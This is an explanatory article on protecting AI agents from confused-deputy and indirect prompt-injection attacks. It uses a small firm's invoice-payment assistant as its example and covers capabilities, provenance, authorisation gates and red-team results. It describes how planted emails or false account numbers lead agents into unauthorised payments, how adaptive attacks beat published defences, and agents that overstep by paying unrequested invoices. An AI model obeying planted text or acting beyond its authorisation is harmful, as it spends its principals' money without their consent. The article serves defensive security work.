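# Keeping AI agents from creating or widening their own authority: defences against confused-deputy and prompt-injection attacks

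## How text an agent reads becomes a request it makes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It may search a mailbox, open web pages, edit files or send money, using permissions that belong to someone else, usually the person or firm that started it. Much of what it reads comes from other people. Anyone can email a company or publish a web page, and some people write text intended to steer the software that reads it. If they succeed, the agent uses its owner's authority (the set of effects a program can cause, directly or through others) to do what they want. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, a term Norm Hardy coined long before AI agents existed.

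Developers can try to make the model notice and ignore planted text, through training, careful wording or a filter. Or they can assume that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, and design the surrounding software so that a misled model still cannot pay a stranger. The second approach takes more work, and it needs some justification because the first has improved a great deal.

### The loop

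A language model only produces text, by picking a likely continuation of the words it is given. An ordinary program called the *harness* assembles the model's input, receives its requests and runs the tools.

Take a small firm whose assistant has three tools. It can read the firm's mail, fetch web pages and pay suppliers. The office manager types a request to pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier, and the following happens:

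1. The harness puts together one long text, which holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the manager's message.
2. The model continues that text with a *tool call*, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments. Here the tool is the mail search and the argument is the supplier's name.
3. The harness recognises the structure, runs the search and adds the emails it found to the end of the text.
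4. The model receives the whole text again, now longer, and writes a second tool call, this time for the payment tool, with an amount and an account number.
5. The harness runs the payment.

A tool call is only text, with no effect, until the harness runs it. Before then, a program can inspect it, compare it with something else or discard it. The natural place for a check is therefore between steps 4 and 5. The simplest harnesses have no check there, so they run the final call even though its account number came from an email.

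### One string of text

Most software keeps its instructions apart from its data. A payroll program can read names from a file without the risk that a name will change how it calculates tax. Language models don't separate instructions from data in this way. Mint explains that a model receives a string of text and produces the next word, whether the string holds a question, a command or a thousand-page document with a command buried in it.

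Harnesses label the standing instructions, the user's messages and the tool results, and developers train their models to rank the standing instructions above the other two. But the labels reach the model in the same stream as everything else. Training makes the model usually follow the labels, but software doesn't enforce them. An email that imitates the tone and layout of a standing instruction can sometimes get the model to treat it as one.

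*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks that plant instructions in material an application retrieves. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to talk a chatbot out of its own rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an indirect attacker needs no access to the chatbot, only to something it is likely to read. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. In Bing's browser sidebar, text on a web page could redirect the model even when a human visitor could not see the text. The attacker did not have to script the details, because the model could often work out steps towards a goal it was given. They compared the attack to running arbitrary code, since a retrieved document could control whether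 and how the application called other services.

The term now covers two things that a stranger can plant in material an agent reads during a legitimate task, and the invoice shows why it helps to distinguish them.

### Planted instructions and planted data

Suppose a stranger has sent the firm a message, and the mail search in step 3 returns it along with the supplier's real one.

In one version the message contains a *planted instruction*. It addresses the assistant and tells it to pay a certain account. The manager never asked for that, so if the model complies it has taken an order from somebody with no right to give one. In the other version the message contains *planted data*. It gives no orders to anybody's software. It looks like an ordinary invoice, or a note that the supplier has changed banks, and it states a false account number. The model then does what the manager asked, which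 was to pay the invoice, and the money goes to the wrong place. (Human bookkeepers fall for this too.)

A model that never obeyed strangers would be safe from the planted instruction, but it could still use the planted data, because the task requires an account number and the manager did not supply one. In both versions, nothing between the tool call and the bank compared the account with one the firm had already confirmed. A payment tool that accepts only confirmed accounts stops both attacks, and nobody has to decide whether the email was an attack.

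### What happened to twelve defences

The more obvious fix is to catch the planted text before it does harm. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and most of the papers introducing them reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences again. The group included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

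They objected that most of the original tests had replayed a fixed list of known attacks or run a generic attack program on a small budget. A real attacker learns how the defence works and keeps trying. So the group used attacks that improve by trial and error: propose a text, run it against the defended system, score the result, adjust the text and repeat. Of the four methods they used, one relied on gradients, the mathematical signal also used to train models. Another used reinforcement learning, and a third used a genetic search in which a language model suggested the mutations. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

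Nine of the defences that they tested against prompt injection gave these results:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Delimiters mark which text is trusted | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
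| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. A tenth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. The attackers got past this check while also switching the model to a different task. The last two defences mainly targeted users seeking forbidden content, and did no better.

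The percentages do not rank the defences, because the group tested each one on benchmarks suited to it. A fair objection is that the attackers had unrealistic advantages. Against the detectors, for instance, the search program could see the detector's confidence score after every try, which a stranger emailing a small firm could not. The human competition partly answers this objection, because its participants had limited information and feedback and still beat the defences in every scenario tested. On a subset where the group compared the two, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively 100%. The collective figure counts one success among hundreds of people as enough, which is a reasonable way to model attacks from the internet.

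Many of the attack texts that worked read like office policy, or like a routine step to complete before the real task. A detector given only such a sentence cannot flag it without also flagging a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having as part of a larger defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attempts.

Planted data is even harder for this kind of defence to detect. MELON looks for tool calls that the agent would make even without the user's request. In the invoice example, the user did request a payment, so a false account number would not produce a stray call for MELON to find.

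### The latest system cards

The defended models in that study are now old, and newer ones resist injection much better. Developers publish their test results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany a release. These results are hard to compare because they measure different things.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79% success rate for the defending model, up from 96.23%, averaged over the individual queries of an automated attacker. About one query in 480 got through. If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.21%, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but sending 330 emails costs very little. OpenAI also trained Astra against an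 automated attacker from the same line of work, known as GPT-Red, so the test probably favours the model somewhat.

The second figure comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or call tools. The goals of these attacks included unauthorised payments. Astra, with safeguards on, had an 8.5% chance of at least one attack succeeding within 15 attempts at a given scenario, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

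Anthropic's models do better on Gray Swan's tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15. That 2.0% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because Anthropic's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% and OpenAI's was 27.0%, so the two companies cannot have run quite the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. However, Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

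Some of the lowest attack success rates were measured on the whole product, not the model alone. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, 31.5% of attacks succeeded without the added safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software across 129 browser scenarios. A firm that connects the same model to its own harness does not necessarily get the safeguards. It may also choose a cheaper model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work, roughly matched the larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray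 Swan's benchmark.

Attackers now have to work much harder than in 2025, but there is still a case for checks outside the model. Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading. The injection tests also measure whether planted *instructions* can redirect an agent, so a good score is little evidence that the agent would catch a false account number in the text it reads.

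One set of OpenAI's results comes closer to the invoice. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic office applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, and counted outcomes the user had not wanted. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, and it fell to 4.3% when the model also had a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same policy cut the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so such rates should not be expected in ordinary use. But the policy was more text for the model to read, so whether the user got a chance to approve a payment still depended on the model following it.

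### Planted text in the wild

Most of the well-known injection attacks are still demonstrations by researchers, according to SC Media. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections that other people had planted on the public web. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. A program first looked for phrases typical of known injections. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether each match was out of place in its document, and people reviewed what was left. This filtering was necessary because most of the raw matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection.

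Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners hid jokes that changed an assistant's tone, or asked for certain context to appear in summaries of their pages. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Others tried to keep AI agents away, and one site lured them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data and some commands that would have deleted a user's files, but these looked like experiments or pranks by individuals and seemed unlikely to work. It found little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

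Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google did not give the starting number, so the percentage gives little idea of how many attacks there were. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

Web pages are only one way for injected instructions to reach an agent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists site owners, outside contributors and adversaries among those who can embed instructions in a page. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and private email, where the message with the wrong account number would arrive. Even if it included email, a search for typical injection phrases would not have found that message, since a false invoice need not contain any.

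## The confused deputy: naming a thing and being allowed to use it

In the invoice example, the payment tool would send money to any account number it received, no matter who supplied it. Programs had this weakness long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy noted that he had changed some inessential details.

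### The compiler and the billing file

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. Staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. For this they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in that directory.
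3. The same directory held BILL, the file with the billing information.
4. A customer came to know the name BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

A faulty line of code is hard to find here. Hardy pointed out that the compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody granted the compiler its licence.

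Hardy also considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse BILL by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added to the directory. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protecting. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

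He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, which it could not keep apart. It should have used the licence to write statistics and the customer's permission to write debugging output. But its request to the operating system contained only a file name, with no place to specify which permission to use.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for anyone entitled to go through. The compiler's licence was ambient because it applied to any file in SYSX whose name the compiler passed on, for whatever reason.

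### The argument, tried on the invoice

The case generalises to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

- A program, the deputy, serves several parties.
- It holds permissions from more than one of them.
- A request names a resource without showing whose permission applies.
- The deputy's own permission therefore decides the matter, even if the person behind the request has none.

The assistant in the invoice example is supposed to serve only the firm. Unlike Tymshare's customer, who had a right to run the compiler, the stranger has no right to run anything. But the model may follow instructions in the stranger's email as well as those from the manager.

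The deputy holds no permissions from the stranger, though, so the invoice case differs from Hardy's account. His argument still holds, because an attacker only needs the deputy to have a permission that the attacker lacks. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) uses this weaker definition, in which a user lacks a privilege and sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. An email with planted instructions meets all of these conditions. A false invoice is less clear, because it only supplies a value for the manager's own request, but it counts if "request" covers any input that shapes the call. That reading is more useful to someone designing a payment tool, because the money is lost either way.

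The tool call closely matches Hardy's pattern. It contains an amount and an account number, but nothing to show whether the account number came from the manager, the firm's records or a stranger. The bank checks the firm's credentials, finds them valid and pays.

The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler. Programmers could rewrite the compiler to use one permission for statistics and another for debugging output, but they cannot do the same for a language model, which receives everyone's words as one text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

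### A browser as the deputy

The best-known confused deputy on the web is the browser. Suppose the office manager logs in to the firm's bank. The bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session, and the browser attaches it to later requests to the bank. The manager then opens an unrelated page, and code on that page makes the browser send the bank a request. If the browser attaches the cookie as usual, the bank may treat the request as the manager's own. Security researchers call this *cross-site request forgery*. (In server-side request forgery, the deputy is a server that makes network requests.)

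*awesome ocap*, a reading list on capability systems, traces the attack to a logic error in access-control lists, which record who may use each resource. The bank correctly records that the manager may make payments, but it does not check who chose this payment.

A common fix is for the bank to put an unpredictable value in its own forms and refuse any request without it. The browser prevents the unrelated page from reading the bank's forms, so that page cannot supply the value. This defence would not help if an agent filled in the bank's form itself. The request would come from the right page with the right value, but the account number could still have come from a stranger's email.

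### What capabilities fix

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries permission to use it. Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A customer would have supplied a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer who knew the name BILL but had no capability for it could not have made the compiler write there, so the compiler would not have needed to inspect any file names.

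Miller and colleagues credit this to two properties. First, a program must select the authority it uses, as a person selects a key. A careful program can label each key with its purpose, but a careless one could still try every key until one fits, so removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable but doesn't guarantee that programs will avoid it. Second, nobody can designate a resource without also conveying the authority to use it. Miller and colleagues argue that an attacker therefore cannot get at a forbidden resource merely by naming it to a deputy.

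*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) claims that its framework, Skillware, "eliminates the confused deputy vulnerability" by replacing ambient authority with capabilities and least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs.

Capabilities help a lot in the invoice example. The firm can give the agent a separate capability to pay each supplier the firm has confirmed, in place of a tool that can pay any account. The agent may still read the false account number, but it has no capability to pay that account.

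But the capabilities have to stay outside the model's text. Miller and colleagues note that some systems represent a capability as a string of bits, which can spread wherever data can, while most capability systems store capabilities separately from data. If the model handled a secret payment code as text, planted instructions might get it to copy the code into an email. The harness should therefore hold the capabilities, and the model should write only a label, such as "paper supplier", which the harness looks up among the capabilities this agent has.

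### A payment the agent is entitled to make

The label brings back part of the problem, because a stranger who can influence the model can influence which label it writes, and when. Suppose a planted email falsely reports that last month's payment to the paper supplier failed, so the assistant pays a second time. The account is correct and the assistant rightly holds the capability, but it has been misled into using it when no payment was due. The attacker may be the supplier, or somebody who wants to cause trouble.

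Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), showed that this gap is general. They gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks in a programming-language setting and found that capabilities cannot prevent all such attacks. According to *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), capabilities block an attacker who supplies the reference to the protected resource, but not every attack in which the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences its use. The attacker might control a value, such as the amount in the invoice example, or a condition that determines which protected action occurs, such as whether the last payment went through.

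Rajani and colleagues also studied *provenance*, a record of which parties influenced each value. A version that tracks only explicit influence on values misses attacks in which the attacker controls a condition. The full version also tracks influence through conditions, and they proved that it prevents confused-deputy attacks in the small language they studied. *Type-Confusion Security* (2026), which uses a token exchange service as its example, likewise describes information-flow tracking as a less error-prone solution than capabilities.

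Full provenance is awkward to apply to a language model because every word the model writes may depend on all the text before it. Once a stranger's email is in that text, a strict record would have to list the stranger as an influence on every later tool call, including the correct payment. David C, drawing on an online discussion, recommends a rule with much the same effect: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's email could no longer pay anyone. That is safe, but the assistant's job was to pay invoices that arrive by email, so another component would have to make the payment.

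*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain it acts for. Whether this helps depends on who counts as part of the chain. The second payment goes through if only the manager and the firm count, but if the stranger counts too, the shared permissions include no payments at all.

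A firm can also make each capability narrower. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes capabilities that specify a holder, a purpose and a set of permitted destinations. To pay the paper supplier, the firm might issue a capability for a single payment of October's invoice, up to a fixed amount. A misled assistant could not use that capability to pay twice, but it might still pay too early or pay for paper that never arrived.

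### Similar failures with different causes

*Privilege escalation* means gaining new permissions. A confused-deputy attack looks like this from the stranger's side, because the stranger can now spend the firm's money, but the agent's own permissions do not change. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the two as separate threats to agents. It describes the confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In its version of privilege escalation, planted content leads an agent to acquire or exercise permissions beyond what its task requires, for instance by requesting a broader scope. A firm that watched only for new permissions would catch that request but miss a confused-deputy attack such as the payment to a false account.

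An ordinary software bug can cause harm without an outsider's involvement. If the payment tool misplaced a decimal point, the firm would overpay suppliers who had done nothing unusual, and correcting the tool would solve the problem. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, worked as designed. The fault came from combining that design with a permission that somebody added later.

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody has misled it. Asked to pay the paper supplier, the assistant might notice two other overdue invoices and pay those as well. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, separate this from an attack by checking four things:

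- whether the agent is pursuing an objective the user authorised
- whether each action serves that objective
- whether its instructions come from authenticated sources
- whether information flows only where permissions allow

They define indirect prompt injection as a failure of two of these checks, in which the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and as a result takes an action that does not serve the user's objective. The two extra payments may fail the check on actions, but no outsider gave an instruction.

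The false account number is again the hard case, because the assistant follows no instruction from the stranger and its payment appears to serve the manager's objective. Only someone who has the correct account number can tell that it does not. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks assume information that real systems may not be able to obtain perfectly, such as which input caused an action. Checking the payment against a list of confirmed accounts does not require that information.

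### The no-widening rule

That check is of little use if the agent can add an account to the confirmed list. A second kind of protection, the *no-widening rule*, therefore limits changes to the agent's authority. Anything that originates with the model may reduce that authority but may not add to it.

To state this formally, let *A*(*t*) be the set of effects that the agent can cause, directly or through other programs, under the permissions in force just before step *t*. For every step *t* that originates with the model, the rule requires

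*A*(*t* + 1) ⊆ *A*(*t*)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. Only an event outside the model may add to the set, such as the manager confirming a new supplier in a program the agent cannot operate.

Since the rule holds at each step, it also limits the whole session. If outside events have added the sets *G*₁ to *G*ₖ by step *t*, then

*A*(*t*) ⊆ *A*(0) ∪ *G*₁ ∪ … ∪ *G*ₖ

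where ∪ joins sets together. An auditor who wants to know whether the assistant could have paid a certain account needs the starting permissions and the list of additions. The auditor does not have to predict what the model might write.

*A*(*t*) includes only what the agent can do "under the permissions in force". If it also included everything the agent could do after changing its own permissions, no change could break the rule, because whatever the agent gained would have been in the set from the start. Creating a file can also look like an addition to the set, because an agent can usually edit a file it makes. The starting set should therefore describe the permission as "write anything in this folder", which covers files that do not exist yet.

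A tool call that the model writes after reading a stranger's email still comes from the model, so the rule applies to it. The email's arrival is an outside event, but it should not add authority either. The rule requires an outside event for any increase in authority, but developers still have to decide which outside events are sufficient.

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) applies a similar condition to chains of requests. It requires the authority context of each valid later step to be a subset of the original request's. This is stricter than the no-widening rule in one way, because the limit comes from the request rather than from everything the agent holds. If the manager's request covered only the paper supplier, the assistant could not use its capability for the electricity company. The no-widening rule alone would allow it to, because using an existing permission adds nothing to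 the set.

### Can anyone prove that a right will not spread?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no single program can determine from the rules of every permission system whether an agent could ever obtain a given right.

They modelled a permission system as a table. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then performs a sequence of simple operations, which add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. A command *leaks* a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not contain it. Leaks are often harmless, as when a user shares a file. The *safety* question is whether, from a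 given starting table, any sequence of commands could leak a particular right.

The proof builds a permission system that simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols. Each square of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. A symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and another such right marks the machine's position and current state. The commands reproduce the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. One right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine whether this will happen for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can answer the safety question for every permission system.

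The result covers permission systems in general, and Harrison and colleagues wrote that it should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would have to consider restricted or individual cases. They found two restrictions that make the question answerable. If every command performs only one operation, an algorithm can answer it, although they considered such systems unrealistic. If no command can create subjects or objects, the number of possible tables is finite, but checking them may take impractically long. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected the proof for single-operation commands, which had wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored. The general impossibility result still stands.

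Other restrictions work much better. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system, also in 1976, in which the question can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. But not every restriction makes the question decidable. According to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, it remains undecidable in monotonic systems, where nothing can delete a right.

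An example from Tripunitara and Li shows how a restriction can make the answer easy. Alice owns a file, and the system has six commands. Only one can add the right to read a file, and it works only for a subject who already has that right and owns the file. Nobody has the right to read at the start, so nobody can ever obtain it, however many subjects and files the commands create.

The no-widening rule allows the same kind of proof. A developer can check the commands available to the model one at a time. If none of them can add to the agent's authority, the developer does not need to search through sequences of commands.

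The check has to include what other programs do with the agent's output. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticise analyses that treat the arrangement of access rights as the only thing controlling access. For an agent, the table of access rights might show only permission to edit a text file. If the harness reads its list of approved tools from that file, the agent can give itself a new tool by editing the file, without changing the table.

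## Offering a tool and authorising a call

The firm in the invoice example could protect its money by taking away the assistant's payment tool. Without it, the assistant cannot pay a stranger, however badly an email misleads it. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for this kind of prevention because an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives. A short list of tools also limits the damage from an agent's poor choices. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents often pick a more powerful tool than they need.

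But the firm wants its invoices paid, so the assistant has to keep the payment tool. Having the tool doesn't determine which payments the assistant may make. Each payment still needs a decision about whether to allow that amount to go to that account at that time. An *authorisation gate* is code outside the model that makes this decision before the call takes effect.

Many harnesses check each call against a schema, which might require the account number to be a string of digits and the amount to be a number. A stranger's account number would also pass, so this check doesn't establish that the call is authorised, though it is easy to mistake for one that does.

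OAuth has a similar gap. This standard lets a person give one service access to their account on another without sharing a password. The access comes in *scopes*, named permissions such as reading contacts or making transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers an operation but not the values supplied to it, so the receiving service cannot distinguish the transfer the user wanted from any other.

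### Complete mediation

The gate is based on *complete mediation*, a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, rather than checking only once when a session starts. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permissions may have changed. Under another of their principles, *fail-safe defaults*, the system refuses everything the rules don't permit.

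*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies complete mediation to agents by requiring authorisation for each tool call, including calls that only read, because reading also uses somebody's authority.

*A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) divides the control of bandwidth reservations on routers into two parts. A *policy decision point* applies the rules, and a *policy enforcement point*, located where the requests pass, carries out the decision. The two can run on the same machine. The enforcement point must consult the decision point even about a request that carries no policy information. Otherwise a sender could avoid the rules by leaving that information out.

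In the invoice example, the enforcement point belongs in the harness, and the decision point can be a short function that can read the firm's list of confirmed accounts. Separating them lets the firm change its rules without changing its tools. But the function can only check calls that reach it. If the assistant also had a general command-line tool and the bank credentials, it could pay somebody without the function running.

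### What three frameworks leave to the developer

Few firms write a harness from scratch. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of three popular starting points: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. For each, he examined whether, after the model writes a tool call, a deterministic check of the actual argument values must succeed before the call takes effect. He recorded the exact version of the code, so anyone can look at the same lines.

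None of the three has such a check by default. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually validate the shape of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop it. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit lets developers choose which actions to allow and use a key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency or customer the model supplied.

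(Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating". This is not the sense in which Hardy used "capability", and none of these tool lists ties a permission to a particular account.)

In a demonstration, he also gave LangChain's ordinary dispatch code a scripted tool call to change a merchant's payout account in a mock payment system, and the account changed. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the call was scripted, the demonstration is evidence of what the framework does once a model has been misled, but it doesn't measure how often models are misled.

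Mellafe Zuvic audited source code, so he also could not tell how many firms have added the human approval step that LangChain and LlamaIndex both support, or whether Stripe's remote server applies its own checks. He tested no live service and does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. He thinks the frameworks leave the missing check to the developer. That seems fair, but a developer who doesn't know this will end up with a payment tool that sends money to any recipient the model specifies.

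### ScopeGate on the invoice

Mellafe Zuvic wrote a gate of his own, called ScopeGate. Suppose the firm installs it with a policy that lists the payment tool, the confirmed supplier accounts and a ceiling of $1,000 per payment. The assistant has read the stranger's email and now asks to pay the false account. ScopeGate goes through these stages:

1. **Scope.** The tool has to appear in the policy. The payment tool does, so the call continues. ScopeGate would refuse a tool that the policy doesn't mention, or a misspelt version of one that it does.
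2. **Authorisation.** Every argument that the policy restricts must match an allowed value. The false account is not on the confirmed list, so the call ends here.
3. **Money ceiling.** If the account had been correct, the amount would have to be an ordinary number between zero and $1,000.
4. **Idempotency.** An *idempotency key* is an identifier for one intended action, which lets the receiving service recognise a repeat. If the policy requires a key for this tool, the trusted part of the harness has to supply it.
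5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every stage. An error inside the gate counts as a refusal.

The fourth stage could stop the duplicate payment from the previous section, where a planted email falsely reported that last month's payment had failed. But ScopeGate's published algorithm checks only that there is a key, not whether it has been used before. The duplicate fails if the firm issues one key per invoice and the payment service refuses to act twice on the same key, but the supplier gets paid twice if the harness makes a new key for every call.

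No language model takes part in these decisions. Mellafe Zuvic extends this to the policy itself, which must stay fixed for the whole conversation and contain nothing that comes from a model's output, even indirectly. That rules out policies that a model writes from the user's request.

### An amount that was not a number

An early version of ScopeGate had a bug in the third stage. NaN, short for "not a number", is a special value that represents undefined results such as zero divided by zero. It can turn up where a program expects an amount, and checking whether it is greater or less than something always returns false.

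The early version used a simple greater-than comparison. A check of this kind looks like:

*refuse if amount > ceiling*

With NaN as the amount, the condition is false, so the check does not refuse and the call goes on to the next stage. The repaired version reverses the burden:

*allow only if the amount is finite and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling*

The comparison with NaN is still false, but a false result now means refusal. The repaired check also stops infinities and negative amounts, and Mellafe Zuvic made it reject values such as true and false, which a programming language may silently treat as numbers. The two versions agree for every ordinary amount between zero and the ceiling, so normal use would never have exposed the bug. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this as a reason to keep protection code small enough for people to inspect line by line.

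### What the tests covered

A set of 48 deliberately awkward calls exposed the bug, using altered spellings, invisible characters, wrong data types, strange amounts and missing keys. The repaired ScopeGate allowed none of them. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack the gate for 40 rounds and told it the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate rightly allowed.

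He also tested a situation much like the invoice example. Two inexpensive models handled payments and received what looked like a routine update to financial details, a common form of business email fraud. Each model tried to make the unauthorised payment in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked it every time.

The evidence is weakest for legitimate calls. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of the ten tested, but a gate that wrongly refuses one in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time. A firm that pays hundreds of invoices would want a much larger test. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the gate, the policy and the tests himself, and he says the results of zero apply only to the attacks and budgets he tried.

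Mellafe Zuvic drew on his companion test of 27 models to find out how often a gate would be needed. The planted text presented a forbidden action as a step the model had to take to finish the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at an average rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at 0.189. The test harness blocked any real effect, so these rates measure attempts rather than breaches. Individual models varied widely. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, and both groups contained models with high rates. He sorted the models by price and suitability for high-volume work, so the grouping is not evidence of which models firms run.

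Still, a firm choosing a cheap model for routine invoices has more reason than most to install a gate. The gate limits where the money can go, whichever model the firm picks. It doesn't make a misled model do the job properly, so the real supplier may still go unpaid.

### Checking where the account number came from

A policy can check an argument against a list of accounts. AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) describe in *AGENTCAP*, also checks where the value came from. Its policy marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request and certain fields in the application's own records, and others as untrusted, such as the text of emails. The policy also names the arguments that matter for security. In the sample banking policy, the recipient of a payment is one of these, and AgentCap refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted text.

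AgentCap uses a much simpler form of provenance than the one Rajani and colleagues studied. It checks whether the value itself appears in a trusted source, rather than tracing everything that influenced the model, so reading a stranger's email does not disqualify every later call.

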